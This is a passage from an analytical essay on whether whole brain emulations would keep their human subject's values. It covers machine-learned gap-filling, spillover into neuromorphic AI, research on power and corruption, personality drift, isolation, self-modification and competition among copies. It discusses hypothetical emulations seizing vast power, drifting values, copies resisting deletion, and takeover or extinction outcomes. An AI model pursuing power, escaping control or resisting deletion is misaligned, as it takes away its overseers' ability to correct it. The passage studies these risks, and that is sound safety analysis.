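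The emulation would also need a body, real or simulated. People with severe paralysis lose most of their movement and sensation but remain sane and able to communicate, so one sceptic's view that an upload would need the illusion of a body and of an interesting world to stay sane may be too strong. But even a paralysed body supplies the brain with hormones and with signals of tiredness and hunger. A woman might be cautious partly because her stomach turns at the thought of hurting someone. If her simulated body held every signal at a calm average, she might still know that an act was wrong but lose the feeling that used to stop her. If the programmers set the stress signals too high, she could live in permanent alarm, which might make her less kind.

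### Filling the gaps with machine learning

A project can train software to estimate what it cannot measure. Zanichelli and colleagues, like Kording and colleagues, want software, trained first on small animals, to infer what a cell does from its structure. Their leading example is a mouse study which found that the size of a synapse predicts its strength. Benson-Tilsen replies that predicting strength recovers one electrical property and leaves out the slower chemical changes.

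A bolder method trains a network to predict brain activity as a language model predicts text. Davidad thinks this would be slightly better than imitating words, but still different in kind from a true emulation. A team that measures the physical causes of the brain's activity, such as its membranes and their proteins, can deduce what the brain will do next, whereas a trained network extrapolates from what the brain has done before. Beyond the recorded data, the network's behaviour depends on which patterns its design happens to favour. Thiergart worried that such a system might match a person's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in situations outside its training.

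The contrast is less sharp in practice, because davidad's own plan includes machine learning. He would hire a team to learn how to turn a map of synapses and proteins into equations for the brain's activity. But scientists could check a learned rule for one type of cell against living tissue. They would have much more trouble checking a component trained only to make the whole emulation perform well.

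Benson-Tilsen objects most to this last kind of training, and argues that every gap a project fills this way weakens its case that the emulation is safe. Many components could make a mind work, but only a few of them would work as the subject's own did. It is also much easier to measure whether a program is useful than whether it is still a particular woman. So training will tend to find useful parts that add to the emulation's abilities without making it much more like her.

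Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a copy that is just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges. A team might, for instance, capture the fast electrical behaviour of a subject called Anna but be unable to measure how her synapses change. The team could then train a substitute learning rule and keep the version that makes the emulation learn new work fastest. During the first 30 seconds, the substitute would change almost nothing, so the emulation would answer every question as Anna would.

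Anna hates to betray a confidence. If she did it once, she would lie awake over it and be more careful afterwards. Her emulation starts with the same dislike, because the scan recorded it, but it learns by a substitute rule that the team chose because it improved performance. When the emulation lets a secret slip and a job goes faster, this rule makes the next slip a little easier. After six months of subjective time, the emulation no longer minds, though it remembers that it used to. At 1,000 times human speed, those six months would take about four and a half hours.

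A more cautious team could leave out the substitute rule. The emulation would then keep Anna's dislike of betrayal, but it would again be unable to form new memories. That would make it far less useful, so any project that needs results has a reason to add the rule.

One reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay suggested that random noise in every neuron might average out. Benson-Tilsen instead expects whole processes to be missing or distorted, and the errors to compound. Benson-Tilsen's example is an emulation that fails to feel dread about things it should dread.

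Others would leave out most of the biology. In reply to Byrnes, a member of the "Lo-Fi Uploading" group at the 2023 workshop proposed filling a mouse's laboratory with cameras and sensors, then training a network until the simulated mouse it controls behaves exactly like the real one. On this view, enough records of a brain's inputs and outputs would indirectly reveal its structure, and receptor proteins would hardly matter. The 2026 memo accepts that such training could probably capture the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but considers it much less likely to capture how their beliefs change over years, because that might require years of examples.

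Sandberg replies in the 2023 dialogue that scientists could test whether a copy is human or only "humanish", rather than guess, by checking whether its responses have the same causes as a living brain's. He also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many things is to be the real thing. He thinks experience in detecting when language models only appear to understand will help scientists design the tests.

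This works best for causes that act quickly and that scientists can disturb in both the copy and living tissue. In Anna's case, they would need to measure how living synapses change over days, then check whether the emulation's synapses change for the same reasons. The original team used a trained substitute because it had no such measurements. The dialogue also warns that researchers could keep adjusting a flexible model until it fitted the data very well and never discover that it was wrong. Dennett's principle is somewhat reassuring about a mind that has to seem human in every way for years, but less so about one that only has to be useful.

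### Partial emulations and AI with no inherited values

In his 2014 article, Bostrom also predicted that emulation work would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular person, before anyone produced even a distorted mind. He considered this an undesirable route to machine intelligence because its builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. Such an AI would not inherit anyone's values, because it would have no subject.

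Benson-Tilsen thinks this danger outweighs the benefits of most emulation research. Before a project can emulate a whole person, it will produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of one neuron, a patch of cortex or a mouse's brain. AI companies are better placed than neuroscientists to exploit these, and could take a mouse emulation, enlarge its cortex many times and train it. Benson-Tilsen believes that a finished human emulation might well be worth its risks, but that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects will stop in that range.

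Secrecy would help only if it lasted for the many years the work would take. A project also could not avoid the problem by copying a brain without understanding it, because a method for copying a whole brain would also work on part of one. Benson-Tilsen grants that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress.

An older version of the worry is that engineers would use brain data to build other kinds of AI. A project would spend decades scanning insects, then mice and monkeys, before it reached a human, and someone would very likely use such expensive data in the meantime. Engineers could train networks to imitate recorded brain activity, which might give an AI as good a start as enormous amounts of text gave language models. These systems would not be copies of any particular person, and they might arrive years or decades before the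 first emulation.

Some people who favour emulation argue that scanning helps AI less than models of neurons do. Evolution fitted the brain's wiring to the behaviour of its own cells, so a wiring map may be of little use to engineers whose artificial neurons behave differently. If so, a funder could speed up scanning and leave the neuron models until later. A scan of a dead brain also contains no activity, so developers couldn't use it to train a network that copies the brain's activity patterns without its wiring. Scanning first would therefore withhold much of what AI developers could use, but it would only postpone the problem, since an emulation needs both the map and the models.

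Byrnes also defends wiring maps. Neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and he doubts that a full map would add much to what AI developers could learn from them. A map records the brain at a single moment, so it shows more about what an animal knows than about how it works out something new. It would be more useful for tracing the drives, which Byrnes hopes to understand well enough to give an AI a good disposition. Even so, he largely agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim to emulate a whole human brain.

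Byrnes wishes that someone could build an unreadable copy of a kind and clever person that broke whenever anybody tampered with it, but he does not believe this is possible. He expects emulation to require an understanding of how the brain works. With that understanding, he points out, people could also give a copy ten times as many cortical neurons and replace its innate drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. He guesses that brain-like AI that copied no one would follow the first emulations within a couple of years at most.

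How much the spillover matters depends on what AI can already do without help from the brain. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The figure is rough, and djbinder acknowledges that an AI model mostly wrote the appendix it comes from. Some of Benson-Tilsen's critics likewise think that AI companies are advancing too fast to need brain data. Benson-Tilsen answers that the case for emulation assumes the human brain still has some important ability that AI lacks. If it does, a project would have to reproduce that ability on a computer before it could emulate a whole person, and others could take the ability at that point.

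The risk would be greatest under a ban on advanced AI research. According to the memo, a ban is the most likely way for emulation projects to get enough time to finish, but anyone willing to break it could then find the methods they were missing in the projects' partial results.

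## What great power does to a decent person

In the earlier example, Ruth's emulation drugged a country's water even though power had not changed her. The more familiar worry is that it would. A project could choose a subject who would never force a tablet on anyone, copy that person without error, and still find that the emulation had stopped caring what other people wanted after a subjective year in charge.

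AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* raises the objection that an emulation running thousands of times faster than a human might amass a great deal of power, which has historically tended to corrupt humans. Its speed would also make it hard for the emulation to deal with people living at normal speed. At 1,000 times human speed, a friend's five-second pause before answering would feel like 83 minutes, so the emulation could have much less human company even as it gained more power over people than anyone has ever had.

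A good copy would make the problem worse, according to an evolutionary argument that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made in *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2008). Ancestors who used power to take more mates and feed their own children left more descendants, but nobody would have backed a would-be chief who announced that plan. So selection favoured people who sincerely believed they would rule better than the present chief, and who felt they deserved the privileges once they were in charge. There is no particular reason an AI built from scratch would have this tendency, but a faithful emulation would inherit it. The argument is speculative, partly because hunter-gatherer bands seem to have been fairly egalitarian and gave few people the chance to rule. Yudkowsky also thinks people can overcome the tendency.

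### Changing, revealing and attracting

"Power corrupts" can mean that power changes people's values. *From power to action* (Galinsky, 2003) assumes that most people experience power at some time and that it then has "metamorphic effects" on them. If that is right, the project has to limit how much power the emulation gets as well as choose a good subject.

Other people think power only reveals values that were already there. The Nautilus article *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) quotes Michelle Obama's remark that being president "doesn't change who you are" but reveals it. If this view is right, any fault that power exposed in the emulation was in the subject before the scan, and a project that screened candidates carefully enough might find it and choose somebody else.

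Power may also attract bad people. The Mirror Inspires, reviewing a book by the political scientist Brian Klaas, reports his view that hierarchy attracts corrupt people but is not bad in itself. If so, the remedy would be to avoid choosing a subject from among those who most want the job.

It is harder than it sounds to tell whether power has changed a person or revealed what was already there. Suppose a man is kind for fifty years and turns callous once nobody can refuse him. His kindness was real, but so was his disposition to lose it, and a perfect scan would contain both. For an emulation, the distinction affects what a reset would achieve. If power had slowly changed the emulation, restoring an earlier saved state would recover the decent version, at least until it held power again. But a reset would not remove a wish that the emulation already had and that power only allowed it to act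 on.

### Giving power to people at random

Experiments can separate the effects of power from the traits of people who seek it, because they assign power at random. Much of this research draws on approach-inhibition theory, which the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson set out in 2003. According to the theory, people with little power have to watch for threats and punishment, so they think before they act and pay attention to what others want. Powerful people have more rewards and freedom, so they focus more on what they can gain, restrain themselves less and come to see others as means to their own ends.

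The theory therefore predicts that powerful people will show more socially inappropriate behaviour but also behave more consistently. Power could both change people and reveal what they were already like, since the effect of removing someone's inhibitions depends on what they were holding back. These effects should be weaker when powerful people have to answer to others or could lose their position, but neither restraint would apply to an emulation that controlled its own hardware.

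Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested the link between power and misconduct with real money. Their first study involved 478 business students at a Swiss university, 162 of whom became leaders by chance. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to pay people sitting in the same room. In the simplest version, the default gave the leader 220 points and a single follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points at a cost to the follower of 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180 in total. The researchers estimated how likely leaders in each group were to enrich themselves at the group's expense:

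| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of what a leader gets out of a decision:

U = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

L is the leader's starting money, x is how far the leader goes in taking more, and l is the gain from each unit of x. Social norms allow x to go up to n, and the leader feels discomfort c(p) for each unit beyond that. Leaders go past the norm only if l is greater than c(p). The model assumes that c(p) falls as the leader's power p rises, so in this model power does change people, by dulling their discomfort at doing wrong.

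The results fit the model, but they also fit an explanation in which nobody's values change. When a leader has three followers, the 60-point loss is split so that each loses 20, and some leaders may sincerely think that less bad than taking 60 from one person. The fourth option triples the prize. Under the formula this should make no difference, because discomfort grows in proportion to the amount taken. But if part of the discomfort comes from breaking the norm at all, someone whose scruples haven't changed might refuse to break it for 50 points and still do so for 150.

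A second study followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Beforehand, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and everyone learned that only about 3% had chosen the harmful option. All the leaders began with one follower and three options. After five decisions, 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers, and after another five they gained a fourth option.

Among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed low never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power grew. The estimated chance that a leader would behave badly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39% in the group that gained power, but stayed at about 14% in the other group. Most of the rise came with the fourth option and its larger prize. The rise after the extra followers arrived was small enough to be due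 to chance.

More than half of the low-power leaders also took the harmful option at least once, against their own stated view of how to behave. They had gained only practice since the start of the game. I think this revealed an existing weakness rather than a change of character, and control over one stranger's pay was enough to reveal it.

Mead (2018) tested whether power changes personality. The team recruited 206 people, measured their testosterone from saliva and told each of them that they had the best leadership score. They then told half that they would be the boss in a group task and control their subordinates and the rewards, and told the rest that they would share control equally. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the team concluded that power makes people more narcissistic and that this leads them to misuse it. The researchers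 suspected one component of narcissism, a sense of entitlement combined with a readiness to exploit others. This is better evidence of a change in personality than a dictator game provides. Still, a questionnaire answered during an experiment may record a passing mood, and the bosses had no time to get used to the job.

### When power makes people behave better

Power may be less likely to corrupt decent people than others. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to study the role of moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's idea of who they are. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among those with a strong one. It also made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a situation, and those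 with a weak one less alert.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to find a safe subject, and it supports the view that power reveals character. But it concerns the feeling of power. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) distinguishes objective power, which comes with a position, from subjective power, a belief about one's own influence that may be mistaken. For example, someone can feel powerful after a good meeting without being able to make anyone do anything.

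Honesty did less to protect people from the effects of power when they had real control over money. Bendahan and colleagues gave their leaders a personality questionnaire several weeks before the game. Those who scored high on honesty took the harmful option less often at the start, but as their power grew, their behaviour worsened about as much as everyone else's. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so both findings can be true, but it would be rash to rely only on the hopeful one about moral identity.

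A meta-analysis by Zhu, He and Sun (2024), *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, weakens the simple claim that power corrupts. It combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found that temporarily giving people a sense of power had no significant overall effect on how much they helped, shared or cooperated. The 29 results from experiments that gave people a powerful role, instead of asking them to remember or imagine one, also showed no significant effect, with an average difference of −0.10 standard deviations and a plausible range from −0.35 to 0.15.

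The average combines large effects in opposite directions. When other people could see what participants did, the powerful behaved better than the powerless, by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see, they behaved worse by 0.37, although the range for that figure just includes zero. Zhu and colleagues base these two estimates on only ten and thirteen results, and their data table lists wholly positive ranges for several negative effects, so the exact sizes need some caution. The pattern is still plausible, and it's bad news for emulation, because a mind that acts a thousand times faster than its overseers can watch does most things unseen.

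Zhang and Wei (2023) studied misconduct, which matters more for value safety than generosity does, and reached a less comforting result. Across 132 samples from 95 articles, people with more power behaved more unethically, while people with more status, meaning the respect of others, behaved less unethically. This is compatible with the generosity findings, because a boss might give to charity as readily as anyone and still be more likely to cheat on expenses.

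Power and respect usually come together in human societies, but an emulation living at a different speed might have power but care little about respect. Whether this would make it behave worse depends on why respected people behave well. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, a 2025 paper, found that power promoted kind acts more than status did when those acts could not improve the actor's standing. Respected people may therefore behave well partly to stay respected, and an emulation that had stopped caring about its reputation would lose that motive.

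### What rulers add

Rulers have held far more power than any student in a laboratory, and for decades. *Power tends to corrupt* cites the sociologists Pitirim Sorokin and Walter Lunden, who found that very powerful rulers, such as the kings of England, were far more likely than ordinary citizens to commit crimes like theft and murder. It also cites Robert Michels, who found that leaders entrenched themselves in even the most revolutionary political parties, until preserving the organisation mattered more than its original aim.

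This record is hard to interpret because power was not assigned at random. Brutal men may have fought their way to power, in which case their crimes are evidence of who gets power rather than of what power does to people. Hereditary kings partly avoid this problem, because an heir did not usually have to seek the throne. But heirs grew up expecting obedience, their rivals sometimes wanted them dead, and no court could try them. A king who murdered his cousin may have differed from his subjects more in the danger and opportunity he faced than in his character.

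Research on organisations has the same difficulty. If senior managers reason less well about moral questions, their position may have affected their reasoning, people who reason that way may seek and win promotion, or something else may cause both. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) therefore set leaders' power experimentally, varying how many followers and payout options each leader had, as Bendahan and colleagues had done.

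Selection can also favour decent people. *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (Dorf, 2016) describes evidence from Keltner's later work that megalomaniacs and sociopaths are less likely than considerate people to gain power in a variety of settings. Members of a group that works well prefer to give power to people who will use it for everyone. If so, office-holders who behave badly are stronger evidence that power changes people, because they started out better than average. It would also mean that a project cannot solve the problem just by rejecting ambitious candidates.

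The Mirror Inspires recounts two shipwrecks from Klaas's book that suggest, but don't establish, that much depends on how power is arranged. After a wreck off Australia in 1629, one survivor organised others on an island to commit more than a hundred murders. A group of young Tongan men, marooned in a later century, shared power and responsibility for over a year, and all of them survived. The groups differed in nearly everything else too, so the outcomes may have had other causes, such as the chance presence of that one man in the first group.

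Hitler and Stalin, two of the worst rulers, used nearly total power mainly to get more power and to hurt people they saw as enemies, rather than to live in luxury as the usual picture of corruption suggests. Stalin may well have believed, long before he ruled anyone, that communism was worth the deaths of many opponents. If so, power let him act on that belief, and his values need not have changed much. Games in which leaders take money from followers measure greed, which was not what made these men so dangerous. Greed may matter even less in an emulation, which has few uses for money beyond buying hardware.

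Power can also mislead people by giving them bad information. One reader of *Why Does Power Corrupt?* noted that rulers pursue odd ideas because their yes-men tell them they are doing good, and praised having an official opposition as a cure. An emulation staffed by its own copies would hear the same agreement even if none of them were flattering it.

### Who resists, and what that predicts

Some people do resist. In the second Swiss study, 67 leaders gained power and had not endorsed the harmful option beforehand, and 13 of them never took it. A project needs only one subject, so it matters a lot whether anyone could have identified those 13 in advance.

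The evidence suggests that we can predict to a degree how power will change a person. Among character traits, moral identity is the best candidate for a predictor, though DeCelles and colleagues tested it against how powerful people felt. Testosterone is another candidate. Bendahan and colleagues found that power worsened the behaviour of both leaders with high testosterone and those with low testosterone, but more than twice as steeply in the high group. Programmers could lower simulated testosterone in an emulation, which might reduce the risk but would also alter the subject's mind in untested ways.

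The larger problem is that the stakes were small. In the second Swiss study, the most harmful option earned a leader an extra $3 a round and cost each of three followers $1.20. The leaders could not extend their power or stop the experimenters from ending the game, and afterwards they went back to being ordinary students. An emulation might hold power for subjective centuries, which could also change it in other ways.

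Results from such small stakes could mislead in either direction. A student who takes $3 may see it as a move in a game and be horrified at the idea of starving a city. Another may refuse the money because $3 is too little to be worth feeling guilty about, but might accept control of a country. A questionnaire that perfectly predicted which student would take the $3 could therefore rank the two in the wrong order as candidates for emulation.

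Historical rulers held power closer to this scale, but none of them took a personality test before gaining it, so researchers cannot learn from their lives which traits would have predicted their conduct. Rulers also still depended on soldiers who could refuse an order and cooks who could poison a meal. Ruth's emulation did not depend on anyone in this way, and psychologists have never been able to study a person like that. Existing research could help a project avoid some bad choices of subject, but it gives no sound basis for trusting anyone with that much power.

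## How values may change with time, copying and self-modification

An emulation could become unlike its subject even if it never held power over anyone. It might live for centuries and change as people do, or somebody might alter its mind to make it smarter. Where many emulations compete, the kinds that multiply fastest will outnumber the rest, so the population's values can shift even if no single mind changes.

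### Centuries of subjective time

Nobody has lived for two hundred years, so the best evidence comes from studies that question the same people again after years or decades. Psychologists usually report the correlation between the earlier and later scores. A correlation of 1 means that people have kept their places relative to one another, so the most conscientious person at the start is still the most conscientious at the end. A correlation of 0 means that the early scores don't help predict the later ones.

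*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 of these correlations from 152 studies. Over 6.7 years, the average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues, covers studies published since 2005 and finds that stability stops rising in young adulthood. Both studies suggest that a 50-year-old subject should change more slowly than a teenager, but the later one gives less reason to prefer a 50-year-old to a 30-year-old.

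What happens after the first decade matters more for an emulation. Suppose the correlation over ten years is 0.7. If changes simply compound, so that each decade's changes build on the last and nothing pulls people back, the correlation after n decades is

r(n) = 0.7ⁿ

This gives 0.17 after five decades and less than 0.001 after twenty. By then, knowing that the subject was unusually kind would be no help in predicting whether the emulation was. But part of a personality may stay fixed while only the rest changes, in which case

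r(n) = s + (1 − s)·kⁿ

Here s is the fixed share and k is the fraction of the remaining correlation that survives each decade. With s at 0.55 and k at one third, the correlation after ten years is again 0.7, but it levels off at 0.55 and remains there after two centuries. Researchers could not distinguish these two futures with a ten-year study.

Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, make the same point by drawing two curves through one set of adult data, one falling towards zero and the other settling at about 0.55. They then looked at studies of neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and low mood, that followed people from early childhood. The correlations dropped quickly and then settled at roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which is evidence that they level off, though at a low level.

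*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the personalities of 1,795 Americans in adolescence and fifty years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. Fraley and Roberts' model had predicted about 0.20, close to the uncorrected figure. But the result doesn't rule out compounding, because a correlation of 0.79 per decade would also shrink to 0.31 after five decades. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) followed 174 people in a Scottish study and found no significant stability in single traits. Damian and colleagues suspect this was due to the method, since teachers rated the children on one question per trait, whereas the later ratings came from the participants and people close to them.

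Anusic and Schimmack (2016) give the most optimistic estimate in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*. They attribute 83% of the reliable differences between people's personalities to influences that do not change. If they are right, the correlation between earlier and later scores should be about as high after twenty years as after ten. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) reports that it was lower after twenty years in later American data, so their model probably overstates the fixed share. The data somewhat favour the view that the correlation levels off, but they do not establish at what level, and no study covers anything close to two centuries.

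Personality is also only a rough guide to values. Many researchers measure values with psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which includes benevolence (concern for the people one deals with), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature) and power (status and control over others). In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times over twelve years. The correlation between people's values in one survey and the next, on average two years later, was about 0.53, and between the first survey and the last it was 0.44.

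If all the movement between rounds had been real change that compounded, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.02 after six intervals. Most of the movement must therefore have been noise in people's answers or passing moods. Dividing the twelve-year correlation (0.44) by the two-year correlation (0.53) removes much of that noise and gives 0.83 as a rough measure of how stable people's real values were over the additional decade. That change is slow, but if it compounded for twenty decades, the correlation would still fall to about 0.02. We can't tell from twelve years of data whether it would.

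Power was the least stable value in the Dutch study, at 0.38 over the twelve years. A project might choose a woman partly because she had no interest in controlling other people, but her present answers would predict her later views on power less well than they would predict her other values.

The usual direction of change is more reassuring. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German studies, lasting 18 and 26 years, and found that all the values they measured changed up to about age 40. As people aged, they cared more about others and about order and tradition, and less about their own success and status. Damian and colleagues likewise found that the average person had shifted half a standard deviation towards maturity, which they measured with traits such as calmness and responsibility.

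An emulation might not mature in the same way, because people age among other people. Behavioural geneticists attribute most of the increase in personality stability over a lifetime to people's environments rather than their genes. Fraley and Roberts describe how this can work. A sociable man picks sociable friends, who expect him to be sociable, and a steady job makes the same demands on him year after year. A scan would record the man but not his friends or job, so his emulation could have a fifty-year-old's habits with much less around it to keep them stable.

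Sociologists disagree about how much a new situation can permanently change someone. In *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey used 183 attitudes and behaviours from an American survey to test whether people lastingly update their views when they learn something or fluctuate around a settled baseline. The baseline account fitted somewhat better. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that this work relied on short studies, and that longer studies find changes in attitudes and values after major life transitions. Becoming an emulation would be a larger transition than any of those.

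Overseers may also expect too little change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime, then compared the answers with records of 166,971 people in four countries. The respondents ranked personality among the things that change least. In the records, average levels of personality traits changed about as much as health, income or life satisfaction, and often more.

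### Isolation and company

A fast emulation would also be lonely, unless it had company that ran at its own speed. The nearest human comparison is with crews sealed off from everyone else. Basner, Dinges and colleagues monitored six men who spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, 2014). Two showed no disturbance, one reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, and another developed lasting insomnia.

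The crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with each other. For most of the mission, the organisers delayed messages to mimic the delays on a flight to Mars. An emulation's overseers would be in mission control's position, and the delays would seem far longer to the emulation.

Unlike Basner and colleagues, who measured mood and sleep, Sandal and Smith (2026) measured values in *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*. Twelve astronauts filled in a questionnaire roughly every thirty days during missions of five and a half to seven months. Pleasure and power became more important to them early in the mission and less important later. Benevolence declined, then recovered towards the end of the mission and after landing. Earlier simulations had found a similar decline in benevolence when crew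 members wanted more privacy.

Isolation can shift the values that matter most here, even in carefully selected people, though in this case the shift was temporary. Benevolence may have recovered because the astronauts had adapted, or because they were about to go home, and an emulation may have no such date ahead of it. Twelve men are too few to show which explanation is right. Crews who spend the winter in Antarctica are the other common comparison, but their stays rarely exceed a year.

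An obvious remedy is to run several emulations together. For most of their history humans lived in small bands, so a handful of companions might be enough. But the emulations would have to share the available computing power, so each would run more slowly. A lone emulation could instead pause while a human friend was thinking, so that the conversation felt normal to it, but the pauses would slow it down too.

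Company helps, but some members of the Moscow crew were unhappy even with five companions. The choice of companions also matters. Astronauts reported more tension when they thought the crew differed in values, which suggests that copies of one subject might get along well. But such copies could all grow colder together without noticing. Emulations of several different people would probably quarrel more but be better able to notice if one of them had changed.

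### Improving a mind by trial and error

Deliberate alteration can change an emulation faster than ageing does. An emulation that wanted to be cleverer could make progress without understanding how its brain produces intelligence. It could copy itself a thousand times, make a small random change to each copy and test them all on the same hard problems. It would then keep the best performer, delete the others and repeat the process with it.

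Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes experiments on thousands or millions of copies. Some copies would receive different teaching, and programmers would alter others to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill, and a few to be better at their work. Sceptics think the brain is too delicate for random changes to achieve much, but some people function well after surgeons have removed half of the brain, and electrical stimulation can already improve performance at narrow tasks.

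Suppose an emulation succeeds in improving itself by trial and error, testing altered copies of itself on a set of problems and keeping the winner of each round. The problems measure only cleverness, so the procedure also keeps whatever other traits the winner has. A change that speeds up reasoning might also weaken guilt, and the copy with less guilt would win the round. In the earlier example, Anna's engineers made this mistake once, when they chose her substitute learning rule by how well she performed. The emulation would repeat it in every round. If each winner's values correlated at 0.98 with its predecessor's, and the changes compounded, the correlation with the original's values after fifty rounds would be 0.36.

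One suggested precaution is to leave long intervals between rounds of self-modification. The slightly improved emulation could use the time to study its own mind and redesign the next round to disturb its values less. It might eventually understand itself well enough to continue without further drift, and the hope is that this happens before its values have changed much. The intervals need not cause much delay, because a year of subjective study would take less than nine hours at 1,000 times human speed.

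A weakness in this plan is that the emulation studying how to prevent drift has already drifted a little. If an early round dulled its sympathy, it may not see the loss as damage, and may deliberately preserve its duller sympathy in every later round. An unaltered copy of the subject would be a better judge, provided it could still follow what the cleverer altered copy was doing. It might have time to, because nobody knows a quick way to measure how clever a mind is. Each altered copy would need long attempts at difficult tasks, and unaltered emulations running at the same speed could watch.

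The other precaution is to stop early. A project might accept emulations only modestly cleverer than any human, with values still close to the subject's, and have them work on designing a safe AI by other means. But both precautions fail if somebody else uses the same technique without them. That is a reason to want strict regulation of emulation, or a single owner, but also a reason for other people to fear the owner. Another drawback is that the procedure suits people who don't mind making broken copies of themselves, which matters when choosing the subject.

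The same reasoning implies that an AI built from scratch would almost certainly either share human goals, with excellent results, or not share them, in which case everyone would die. An emulation would start with human values and lose some of them along the way, so the most likely bad outcome is a future much worse than it could have been but better than extinction. Outcomes worse than extinction would also be slightly more likely than with an AI built from scratch.

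Critics doubt that a small change in goals produces a small change in results. They expect an emulation that has survived many rounds of change to want people around, but to have lost its compassion and kept a taste for power or cruelty. Whether they are right depends on the kind of change. For example, a ruler might care equally that people are fed and that they are free. If the balance shifts to sixty-forty, little happens, because a sufficiently capable ruler can provide nearly all of both. If the concern for freedom disappears, the ruler will give up any amount of freedom for slightly more food. More power reduces the harm from a shift in balance but increases the harm from losing a concern entirely. Random changes to a brain could have either effect, and nobody knows which would be more common.

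### Competition between copies

Selection can also act on emulations that nobody has altered. If a lineage (all the copies of one subject) begins as one emulation in a hundred and grows 5% faster than the others in each round of hiring, it will make up half the population after about 94 rounds. Its members' values will then have far more influence than before, even though no member's values have changed.

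Shulman argues that the winners would be what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to be deleted for the group's shared aims. Much of their advantage would come from saving a worker's state when they are at their best. For example, if a woman is rested, interested and at her sharpest at ten in the morning, her employer could save her state then. Each time a short job came in, the employer would start a new copy from that state and delete it when the job was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations that wanted to go on living would try to escape, so the method works best with ones that accept their deletion.

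Some people might not fear deletion if a copy of them survived. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might fear deletion but accept it for a cause, as soldiers accept death.

In an open market, owners would make copies until an emulation's wage barely paid for the hardware it ran on. A small advantage in productivity would let one lineage outbid the rest for computing power. Governments could forbid such copying, but a country that allowed it might grow fast enough to dominate the others. Such a country would also be more willing to fight. Ordinary people would be appalled by a surprise attack that destroyed the enemy but killed 90% of the attacker's own population, whereas a superorganism of copies could treat the loss as routine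 and use what it gained to replace its members.

Copies who consent to deletion after a short time don't live long enough for their values to drift. This is a form of reset, and it means that copies of one saved person could staff an army, a police force and a civil service permanently. Shulman notes that such a state could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. It might also end competition among emulations, which could be a benefit because competition can change values too. If an alteration raises output but sometimes causes insanity or a change of values, rivals who refuse it go out of business. For the end point of this process, Shulman cites Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which warns that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. This could happen without anyone wanting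 it if minds without those things were cheaper to run.

The economist Robin Hanson, who expects a world of many competing emulations, replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. Hanson observes that in nature and in human organisations, loyalty and shared values are strong in small groups and weak in large ones. A team shares more than a firm, and a firm more than a nation. One reason may be that values are mixed up with the rest of a mind rather than stored separately, so minds that adapt to different work come to want different things. Finding and removing those differences would take considerable resources.

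Deleting the copies early also has a disadvantage. If one copy spends a year on tax law and another spends it on bridges, there may be no way to merge what they learn. An organisation that always goes back to one master version loses most of what its copies learn, and the version that is best on average will be worse at each job than a specialist. Property, contracts and trade already allow strangers with different values to cooperate. An emulation could agree before its creation that it will run for as long as it can pay its running costs.

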